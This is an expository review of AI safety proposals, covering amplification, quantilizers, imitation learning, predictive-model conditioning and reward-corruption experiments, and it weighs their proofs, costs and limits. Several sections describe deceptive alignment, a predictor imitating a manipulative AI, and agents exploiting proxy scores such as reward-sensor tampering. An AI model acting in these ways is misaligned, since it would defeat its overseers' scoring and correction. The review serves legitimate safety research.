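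This objection applies less to IDA than to a single frozen imitator, because every distillation changes the weights. Another commenter suggested much the same process, in which a model works something out in its notes and then trains on the result. Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the training loop, not from imitation, and left open whether such a loop could work. Yudkowsky's objection about short-lived workers applies here too, because a team of frozen copies would have to make at least a little progress on linear algebra before IDA had anything new to distil.

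### Cost compared with training on results

A safe method is of limited use if competitors can build stronger systems for less. Training directly on results needs only an answer and a score, whereas with IDA each training answer takes ten calls to X plus the work of H or H′. A vote of three raises the ten calls to thirty. This extra work falls on training, because the finished model can answer in a single step.

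How much this matters depends on the share of the budget spent on producing answers. Making answers 30 times as expensive multiplies the total cost by about 2.5 if that share is 5%, and by about 15 if it is half. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

A developer could avoid repeated distillation by running a large tree once and training on its answers. Errors would have fewer rounds to build up, but each training answer would require running the whole tree, which for the largest tree described earlier means 1,111,111 consultations instead of eleven.

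IDA has the advantage when results are slow or hard to judge, as in the transit example. But when results are quick and clear, as when a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, training on results takes fewer resources and gives a signal that does not depend on H's judgment. However, training on results brings back the X-and-only-X problem. Yudkowsky thought that solving this and similar problems could easily add two years to a careful developer's work, while a less careful developer went ahead without solving them.

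Hubinger expects imitation to be competitive for tasks that mainly involve thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Even for thinking, the finished model might fall short if some problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. Developers could recover some of that ability by giving each worker a larger piece of the problem, but this would expose the worker to more complex and possibly dangerous inputs. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* argued that IDA should therefore have to compete with less cautious versions of itself. Another warned that a method that looks safe but has not been proven safe could make matters worse, because governments under military or economic pressure would be more tempted to use it than an obviously dangerous one.

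## Whether a learned imitator stays close to human behaviour

Quantilizers and IDA both rely on a trained imitator in place of real people. Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably be safe on its own. But in 2024 they and two colleagues proved that an idealised imitator can be a poor restraint on a system that optimises a score, because the imitator assigns some probability to things that people would never do.

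### Advanced imitators on their own

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Because training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think any argument that imitation would end in catastrophe needs to be unusually rigorous.

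One critic replied that nobody has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so there is no evidence of what people would do with it. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it seemed unlikely to give an AI that much power. This is less reassuring for quantilizers and IDA, which are meant to exceed human ability.

Deceptive alignment is the hardest to dismiss of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer. In this scenario, part of the network has its own goals but passes on accurate predictions of human behaviour until training ends. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would form the beliefs it needs, namely that its outputs affect the world and that it will still exist after the next training update. It would have to understand the world people live in to help predict them, but it could do so without either belief. They also doubt that it would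 survive training. Its only contribution would be to approve a prediction made elsewhere in the network, which doesn't make the prediction more accurate, so training would tend to reuse its parameters for something that does.

They concede that this argument is inconclusive and depends on the network's design. For example, the scheming part might share parameters with the part that imitates people. Even then, they expect the scheming to fade, just as a network that can identify both pictures and music would gradually lose its musical ability if it were then trained only on pictures. This is a plausible account of what training tends to do, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular network is safe.

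*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises a different concern, that a good imitator of human decisions should learn to plan, because those decisions come from planning. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve it as a person would". An imitator biased towards simple explanations might then pursue the goal as well as possible, which could include taking over the world.

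They answer that people never plan that well. Even the enormous effort to make smaller computer chips looks nothing like seizing control of the world to be certain of success. The imitator also has to fit all its data at once, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few would be cumbersome.

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They think AI systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible pose a serious risk of extinction. A quantilizer falls between an imitator and such a planner. Its guarantee depends on how much harm of any kind the imitator causes on average, so an assurance that the imitator will not cause extinction is not enough.

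### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

An imitator is most likely to make mistakes in situations that its training did not cover. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can ask the demonstrator, the person it copies, to choose for it. Unlike earlier proofs about imitation, the paper's proof does not assume that the world restarts after each attempt, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

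The imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, and updates their probabilities each time the demonstrator acts. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. It keeps the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
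2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. It uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose two leading hypotheses disagree about what a hospital manager would do on an unusually crowded evening.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
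| Call in a nurse | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change the rota | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Turn ambulances away | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ask the manager | – | – | 0.20 |

If both hypotheses were equally likely, an ordinary Bayesian imitator would average their predictions and turn ambulances away 10% of the time, while this imitator never turns them away on its own.

Let w be the probability that the imitator initially gives to the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis then stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% if α is a hundredth of w. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved a limit on requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

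expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this total is finite, requests must become rare, although they may never stop.

A further theorem shows that if a sequence of events would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting throughout, it stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. But the bound is very loose. Even with only two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the bound for 1,000 steps is uninformative unless the sequence's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^−4,300. The bound is loose because the imitator can ask for help. An action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, since the imitator may choose it or may ask and have the demonstrator choose it, and these factors multiply over many steps.

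The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation, where it took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It considered about half a million hypotheses about the clients' tastes. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

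The simulation guaranteed that the true hypothesis was on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. To choose α, designers would also have to estimate w, and the paper offers no general way to estimate it.

### Optimising against an imitator

An imitator that assigns a strange action a one-in-a-million probability will almost never take it, but an agent searching for a high score might seek it out. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied agents that maximise a score while staying within a fixed KL divergence of an imitator. Developers often use a similar constraint when training language models.

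Imitation training ensures closeness in only one direction. It heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to what people do, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to what they never do. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, note that language models trained only on prediction therefore produce some text that no human would write. Suppose the managers never turn ambulances away, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. An agent could turn them away every time with a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator, although its divergence from the managers would be infinite.

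More training data would correct this error in familiar situations, but not necessarily in new ones. The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses an idealised Bayesian imitator that assigns an initial probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves that probability.

Any hypothesis about the managers can be given an exception, so that it predicts normal behaviour until the department first has more than 500 patients and maximisation of the score from then on. If the department has never had that many patients, the altered hypothesis has predicted the managers exactly as well as the original, so only its extra length makes it less probable. If the exception takes 20 bits to write, the altered hypothesis has at least 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the original's probability.

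The same change is possible for every hypothesis on the list, so the imitator must give at least about a millionth of its total probability to maximising the score once the department passes 500 patients. An agent that waits until then and then maximises the score has a total KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it continues.

The theorem depends on the length of the shortest programs that describe the score and the new event, plus a technical term and a constant, but not directly on the amount of training. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have not happened yet. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

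No real system considers every possible program. The theorem also shows that a nearly optimal policy fits within the limit, not that training would find it. But if such policies are dangerous, the limit does not reliably exclude them.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent scored points when another program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. Some runs capped the agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 nats, and others at 20.

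With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish this pattern. After several silences, the original model was also likely to stay silent, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent partly succeeded at the same strategy. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's about 89%.

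A limit of 10 nats lets the agent always produce a kind of conversation that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly answered a student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from people than from the model that imitated them. Behaviour can also change a lot when the divergence per token is small. Making the conversations longer without raising the total limit did not make the silences less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent.

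The experiment supports the idea that an optimiser can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator does not rule out. It does not test the whole theorem, because silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to its high score. It also involved only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had not learned to score well.

### A quantilizer with a learned base distribution

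When the base distribution is learned, the quantilizer's 1/q limit applies to the imitator's probabilities, γ̂, instead of the managers' own. The managers' good record therefore does not protect against an action that they would never take but the imitator might.

An imitation error that hardly matters on its own can matter a great deal once the system selects for high scores. In the example with four plans, the managers falsify arrival times once in 10,000 decisions, and a 0.1-quantilizer has a net value of 4.39. Suppose the imitator instead gives falsification a probability of one in 1,000, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and makes small changes to the rota correspondingly less often. The imitator used alone would still have a net value of 0.53, but the quantilizer would falsify the times 1% of the time, and its net value would fall to −3.75.

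The risk described by the 2024 theorem is greatest when q is very small. Suppose a quantilizer chooses once among whole courses of action, and γ̂ gives a total probability of one in a million to courses that eventually switch to maximising the score. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks one of these at most about once in 100,000 choices. At q = 0.000001, it could pick one almost every time. Repeated choices increase the risk, because the permitted increases in probability multiply. Designers would not know the true probability of such courses for a real imitator, so they could not use the theorem to calculate a safe q.

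A quantilizer is still more tightly constrained than the agents in the experiment. A 0.1-quantilizer diverges from its imitator by at most 2.3 nats, and it also limits the probability of each action. If the imitator would take an action with probability one in a million, an agent constrained only by a total divergence of 2.3 nats could take it about 20% of the time, whereas the quantilizer could take it with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

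Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one that asks for help, which they describe as changing the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the demonstrator's, which would restore the quantilizer's original limit of γ(a)/q. But if the hypotheses differ so much that the imitator's probabilities add up to less than q, the quantilizer cannot fill its top fraction and has to ask for help with the remainder. For example, if q = 0.1 and the probabilities add up to 0.05, it would ask for help half the time.

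Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same important hypothesis. They expect any such restraint to limit performance, and hope for "decently-superhuman" systems that avoid catastrophe.

A further problem with using a language model as γ̂ is that the prompt changes the probabilities. Carey pointed out in a 2021 forum comment that a prompted language model can be seen as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a million, the prompt can make a continuation up to a million times likelier than in the model's text as a whole. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer to the results raises this limit to ten million. The usual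 harmlessness of a model's text is therefore weak evidence of what it will write after a very unusual prompt.

### Predictors that predict other AI systems

One of Jermyn's concerns about prompting a language model for exceptional ability was that a model pushed far enough might start to role-play a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which he co-wrote, develops this concern.

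Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of text that could appear in its training data. Given a prompt, the model predicts a continuation that fits the sort of world in which such text would appear. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have been played by a computer. A request for research that no human could produce may likewise lead the model to predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be trying to manipulate its readers.

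Suppose a model estimates a one-in-10,000 chance that people will solve a major research problem this year. It also estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that a manipulative AI already exists in secret and would fake whatever result the user asked about. If the prompt presents a solution to the problem, the model should attribute it to the AI about 91% of the time. If the model instead put people's chance at one in ten, the figure would be about 1%.

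The predictor does not have to be superintelligent for this to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should trust. They also give a harmless example, in which they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI" and it wrote a short article that ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. This is weak evidence, because later training may have taught that model to describe itself as an AI.

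They propose several ways to keep a model predicting people:

- The prompt can describe a world in which powerful AI is less likely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This cannot remove the possibility that a dangerous AI already exists, and every unlikely detail makes that explanation relatively more plausible.
- Developers can train only on text from before powerful AI existed, or remove AI-written text from newer data. The first option gives up useful data. The second requires very accurate filtering, and a malign AI might still persuade people to write what it wanted.
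- Users can divide a project into parts and request a separate, short prediction for each. They should not feed one result into the next prompt, because a year of research appearing overnight looks even less like human work.
- Users can ask for less. They could try a series of increasingly demanding prompts and stop as soon as the answers no longer improve, since asking for more would add risk without any benefit.

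Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompting could at best safely match what some conceivable group of people could achieve, because an AI would be the only plausible author of anything beyond that.

Asking for modest results fits well with quantilization. If one in 10,000 answers to an ordinary prompt imitates a malign AI, a 0.1-quantilizer returns such an answer with probability at most 1 in 1,000, even if those answers always get the highest scores. A prompt that asks for an extraordinary result could make them far more common before the quantilizer selects among them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest also controlling the level of ability with a model that predicts the score of its output before writing it. A user could then request a moderately high score, but requesting one far above anything in the training data would bring back the same danger.

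IDA is harder to reconcile with this approach because it trains a model on answers that earlier copies helped to produce, which makes the model more likely to predict an AI instead of a person. Hubinger and colleagues see no extra danger if the model only predicts the outcome of the IDA process, since the process would produce that outcome anyway. But if a model in any round starts predicting a malign AI, later models that predict the same outcome may copy that AI too.

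## Putting quantilizers inside an amplification process

In IDA, a person turns several copies of a model into something better than one copy, but a quantilizer could do this instead. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, developed such a design between 2018 and 2020 and called it "recursive quantilizers". He came to doubt it, partly because the limit on harm weakens each time the process repeats. The same problem affects any amplification process that selects for high scores at many steps.

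### Recursive quantilizers

An ordinary quantilizer picks an action. The version in Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) picks a whole question-answering system, such as a neural network. The system can answer ordinary questions, such as which rota a hospital should adopt. It can also answer questions about other systems, including which distribution of new systems would be safe to choose from and how to measure a system's quality. The process has four steps:

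1. People supply the first safe distribution and the first measure of quality. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.
2. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the quantilizer's choices, which makes it cheap to draw more systems like them.
3. The process draws two systems independently from the fast model. One supplies a new safe distribution, and the other supplies a new measure of quality.
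4. A quantilizer uses both to pick the next system. Distillation makes this step fast too, and the process returns to step 3.

The process ideally continues until another round changes nothing. Because the two draws are independent, no system grades itself, and one system may detect mistakes that another would miss. Demski left open how to set q.

In IDA, a person makes the final decisions in every round. Demski thought this could make IDA safer but also limit what it can do, since progress depends on how well people divide problems. In his design, people supply examples and criticism, and the systems can then change the method of reasoning. If people believe that HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting one another, is the right way to reason, the process should end up approximating HCH.

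### Learning from unreliable feedback

Demski wanted a system that could learn from people without treating anything they supplied as completely reliable. His example in *Learning Normativity* (2020) is language. Children learn correct English from speakers who make mistakes and from rules that have exceptions, and some end up using it better than their teachers. A pure imitator would learn the mistakes too. Demski set several requirements for a system that learns more as children do:

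- Any piece of feedback may be wrong, and people can say how sure they are of it.
- The system can reinterpret feedback, for example by learning that a rater's judgments are worse just before lunch.
- No score is final. The system learns what people value, how to learn what they value, and so on, and applies lessons from one level to the others.
- People can criticise how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. No part of the system is exempt, and the system generalises from the criticism.

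The last requirement matters because a bad method can produce answers that look good. For example, a system that manipulates its raters will get high ratings, so people have to be able to object to the manipulation itself. Quantilizers seemed a suitable building block because they don't fully maximize a score.

Demski's first version, in July 2018, addressed the problem that designers may not know a safe base distribution. A system could learn one, but learning involves a search, which can exploit errors in whatever score guides it. Demski proposed quantilizing that search. The quantilized search needs a base distribution too, so he proposed finding it with another quantilized search, and so on. At first the system would hardly optimise at all and would mostly ask people questions. He worried mainly that people would struggle to answer them. A manager can judge a plan for the emergency department,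 but would find it much harder to judge a distribution of plans, or a distribution of such distributions.

By November 2020, Demski had turned the idea into a mathematical model, in which earlier quantilizers also chose the systems that supplied q. *Learning Normativity* identifies two serious faults in it. First, the rules for learning from feedback were fixed, so the system could not get better at interpreting it. Second, a malicious system at the start could choose innocent-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear, leaving no malicious systems for people to penalise later. In a 2021 review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy added that a process that examines itself depends heavily on where it starts, and that different processes might not reach the same conclusions.

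The December 2020 version addresses both faults by keeping all feedback in one pool, including criticism of how systems reason, and rereading it in every round. The first measure of quality is based on a literal reading of the feedback, while later ones are supposed to reflect what people meant. If people notice a system ignoring them, they can add the example to the pool, and the first round will then rule out systems that behave the same way.

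One reader objected that the first few comments might lead the system to a bad interpretation that made it dismiss all later ones. Demski replied that restarting training whenever new comments arrived would prevent this, because the literal reading would always come first. He accepted that constant restarts would be impractical. Without them, a partly amplified system could become sure that people were mistaken about something important and stop responding to their corrections.

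### Why Demski came to doubt quantilizers

In the same post, Demski wrote that quantilizers might be the wrong starting point. If a safe distribution has probability c of causing a catastrophe, one quantilizer raises this to at most c/q. Each round builds on the result of the last, so the upper bound keeps rising until it no longer guarantees any safety.

If one in a million systems in every safe distribution is catastrophic and q is 0.1, the first round has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a catastrophic system. Each second-round system depends on two first-round systems and adds the same risk again, so the limit on its risk is 3 in 100,000. After n rounds the limit is (2^n − 1)/100,000, which is about 1% after ten rounds and more than 100% after seventeen.

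This assumes that one bad system always makes the next one bad. Demski had a similar worry, because nothing in the design necessarily corrects a bad choice. If the safe distribution or the measure of quality is poor enough, the next system will be poor too, and it will then help choose later systems.

He hoped that better systems would also be better at detecting catastrophes, so each round would add much less risk than the one before, but he could not show that the improvement would be large enough. In the calculation above, lowering the new risk is not enough, because the inherited risk would still double each round even if every round after the first added none. Later rounds would also have to repair earlier mistakes. If a bad system spoiled the next one only a quarter of the time, the inherited risk would halve each round, and the limit would never exceed 2 in 100,000.

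Another of Demski's objections applies even to the first round. Capable systems that share people's values are rare among randomly chosen ones, so q has to be tiny to find them. But there may be many more capable systems with other, equally coherent values. Suppose one proposal in a million is capable and well-intentioned, and three in a million are capable but pursue something else. Then q has to be about one in a million, and c is at least three in a million. The limit c/q is then at least 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For the limit to be useful, the safe distribution would already have to exclude most of the dangerous systems, so the quantilizer would add little safety.

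Demski also disliked having to pick a single system each time, which leaves no obvious way to combine experts in different subjects. IDA is much better suited to combining them, since a person can consult one copy about construction costs and another about interest rates.

In a later comment, Demski suggested drawing new systems only from close variations on one that people already trust. Designers would then need to assume only that catastrophic changes are rare among small ones. But it is hard to define a small change. A slight change to a network's weights might reverse its measure of quality. Measuring change by comparing the systems' answers is safer, but a system could answer almost every question as before and still prefer a successor with reversed values. Designers could also compare the successors' answers, and then their successors' answers, but each added comparison makes suitable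 systems harder to sample.

Demski also proposed stopping whenever the process could not safely rule out the current system and all earlier ones as inferior. Each new system might have to halve the previous system's chance of catastrophe. In a single line of successors, the total risk would then stay below twice that of the first step. But the systems themselves would estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could be disastrous. He had not worked out in detail how the risk would accumulate.

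### Selecting at every step

A simpler combination keeps the person in charge. Each time a copy of the model answers a subquestion, it draws several answers and picks one from the top fraction q. As with repeated games, the permitted increases in probability multiply. If N steps each use a q-quantilizer, a particular sequence of answers can become up to

(1/q)^N

times as likely as it would be without selection. At q = 0.5, which only discards the worse half of the answers, 20 steps allow an increase of 1,048,576 times. A tree with two levels of delegation and 111 calls allows an increase of about 2.6 × 10^33.

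A process reaches this limit only if every answer in the harmful sequence scores in the top half. If the harm depends on three of the answers, the factor is at most 8. The limit is also much lower if one bad answer is enough to cause the harm and, whatever the earlier answers were, the chance of a bad answer at each step is at most one in a million before selection. A 20-step run then has at most a 40-in-a-million chance of harm, compared with at most 20 in a million without selection.

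That condition is hard to meet in an amplification process because early answers determine what the person asks next. Selecting persuasive early answers could lead the person to questions that an ordinary team would rarely ask, and bad answers to those questions may be much more common. Some harms also need many steps. For example, eric\_langlois imagined workers carrying out a malicious program one innocent-looking instruction at a time.

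Distillation can hide how many selections have taken place. Suppose the designers quantilize only once per training example, when the person gives the final answer, and q is again 0.5. The first model copies an unaided person. The second learns from answers that have gone through one selection, so the factor is 2. The third learns from a person who consults ten copies of the second, so there are 11 selections and the factor is 2,048. Each answer from the fourth depends on 111 selections, even though the model replies in a single step. N therefore has to include the selections made during training.

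### Selecting only once

Designers can avoid this multiplication by training the model through imitation alone and selecting once at the end. They can select either a transcript of the whole process or just a final answer.

Quantilizing over transcripts means running the whole tree several times and picking one run at random from the best-scoring fraction q. No run becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be without this selection, however many calls it contains. The score can also take the intermediate steps into account, for example by penalizing a run in which one copy misled the others.

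The disadvantage is that the system can't correct mistakes as they happen. In the earlier example of 111 calls that each fail 1% of the time, about a third of runs succeed, so designers whose predictor recognises every failure need about three runs to find a good one. A third level of delegation raises the number of calls to 1,111, and only about one run in 71,000 succeeds. Finding one would take about 79 million calls on average. The designers would also need a q of about 1/71,000, which could make a harmful run 71,000 times more likely.

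Selecting at every step takes far less computation here. Drawing each answer twice and keeping the better one takes 2,222 calls and produces a good run about 89% of the time. But a harmful sequence can then become up to 2^1,111 times as likely, a number with 335 digits. Gillen's method of building a plan one step at a time would keep the stricter limit without generating so many failed runs, but only if its forecasts were accurate at every step.

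Quantilizing only the final answer takes less compute because the distilled model replies in one step. At q = 0.1, the designers can draw ten answers from the model and keep the best, which makes any answer at most ten times as likely as before. With perfect distillation and a score that depends only on the final answer, quantilizing transcripts would give no better answers. But the designers lose the chance to examine the working, and a recommendation based on a false cost estimate may look just like a sound one. Selecting among final answers also can't improve the subanswers, so nearly all the extra ability has to come from amplification.

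Both methods measure harm against what the tree would do without selection, not against what ordinary people do. A hospital can check its managers' past plans, but nobody has a record of the advice that a million cooperating copies of a person would give. If amplification has already made the answers dangerous, a 0.1-quantilizer could make them ten times as dangerous. The limit on harm also holds only if discarded runs are harmless. If the copies can send emails or run code while they work, all ten runs can do damage even though the system keeps only one.

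The table compares the two schemes in their original, separate forms.

| | Quantilizer | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the imitator | Actions that are safe on average, include enough good ones, and almost never include things people would not do | Faithful copies of an assisted person's answers in every round, without goals of its own |
| Needs from the predictor | Forecasts good enough to rank actions; the limit on harm holds even if they are wrong | Accurate forecasts of the assisted person's answers or, in the reward version, ratings |
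| Source of superhuman ability | Choosing people's rare good actions more often | Combining many copies and training on the result |
| Proved | For one decision, expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that under γ, and no rule with this limit has higher expected U | Which kinds of problem idealised versions of HCH could solve, but no comparable limit on harm |
| Assumed | γ is safe enough, the imitator matches it, and U leaves out harms but not benefits | Hard questions divide into manageable parts, the person is trustworthy, and both amplification and distillation preserve this |

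## Experiments on small tasks with known answers

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers first tested quantilizers and IDA on small problems with known answers. They gave the quantilizers a misleading score and measured how well they met the true goal. The IDA models had to learn calculations that a conventional program could already do.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They proved that no agent can reliably solve this problem without some assumption about the errors. Without one, the robot can't rule out that the reward for standing in the shower is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

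Choosing at random among high-reward states helps when corrupt states are rare and good ones are common. The quantilizer in the paper explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Unlike Taylor's version, it treats all states as equally likely, so its choice doesn't depend on human behaviour.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and that for any δ at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. Corrupt states then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of the agent's options. Even if they are all worthless, its average true reward is at least

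δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

A higher δ makes the honest options better but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of a possible reward of 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises its observed reward can lose almost everything.

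Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, which gave 0.9 each, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method for learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The last column shows the reward expected from choosing with equal probability among the tiles above the cutoff.

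| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better with two or four goals. Their results varied a lot from run to run, though, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there.

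With one goal, all three cutoffs lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should select the same two tiles and give about the same result. Their results differ by too much to be chance, probably because of how the simulated agents explored the grid or estimated its rewards. A designer who saw only the observed reward would have been misled, because it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The simulations do not test the guarantee itself, because the theorem requires good states to be common and most tiles were worth only 0.1.

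The risk also depends on what the agent chooses among. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, but one that picks a state at random does so only half the time. For tasks where an agent cannot stay in one good state, Everitt and colleagues proposed choosing among strategies that collect their rewards from different places. They described this version as impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

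### Games with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers based on human play in three computer games. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the top fraction q of people's attempts, ranked by a misleading score. Carey compared these agents with an imitator trained on all the attempts and with an optimiser, a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the score.

| Game | Human attempts | Score given to the agent | True goal | What the optimiser did |
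|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

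The quantilizers did better than the optimisers on the true goal in all three games, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, with q at 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates the results.

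Video Pinball is the only one of the three games that satisfies the main assumption behind Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden penalty can only lower the true score. The guarantee limits harm but does not promise an improvement over imitation, so it does not imply that the quantilizers would do best in that game.

The guarantee also applies only to an exact quantilizer, not to a network that has learned to copy one from a limited number of examples. The top 1% is about four of the 380 games in pinball and about 38 attempts in Hopper. Lowering q did not clearly increase even the pinball points, although an exact quantilizer's expected score never falls as q gets smaller. The networks had apparently not learned to reproduce the better games, so the result is weak evidence about whether the theory is right.

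Hopper had another advantage, because human attempts that leaned forward more tended to perform better, so selecting for lean also selected better attempts to copy. In Mountain Car, a smaller q raised the misleading score but did not improve the driving. Either the score was a poor guide to good driving or the networks had too few examples left to learn from.

Even the successful Hopper agent was only an approximate quantilizer. It moved each joint by the average of the movements its network predicted, instead of picking one at random. If half the players would push a joint forwards and half backwards, the average is to do nothing. None of the players would have done that, so the 1/q limit does not cover it.

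*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later tested a related restraint on more realistic tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training a language model from human feedback. In the traffic task, the agent was scored on the vehicles' average speed, while the true goal was to shorten the total commute. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes under a base policy modelled on human driving. When an agent maximised speed, this correlation disappeared and commutes became longer than under the base policy. Penalising the agent for departing from the base policy prevented this and still allowed it to improve on that policy.

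Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the time the agent spends in each state and the time the base policy spends there. For single actions, the same measure is

average under γ of (P(a)/γ(a))², minus 1.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalises favouring actions that are very rare under γ. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of at most 9. An agent constrained only by that limit could take an action that is one-in-a-million under γ about 0.3% of the time. A comparable limit on KL divergence would allow 20%, while the quantilizer itself allows at most 0.001%. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative but do not test them, so their results support staying close to a base policy in general, not the quantilizer's specific rule.

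### Five calculations for iterated amplification

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested IDA on five kinds of calculation. A hand-written program replaced the person, H. The program could split a question into parts and look up simple facts, while the model, X, had to learn to answer whole questions in one step. The last column of the table shows how many times the training process consulted the program.

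| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does an item end up after many moves? | Find where half the moves lead, then repeat from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a list of definitions? | Find the values of the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of all entries that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
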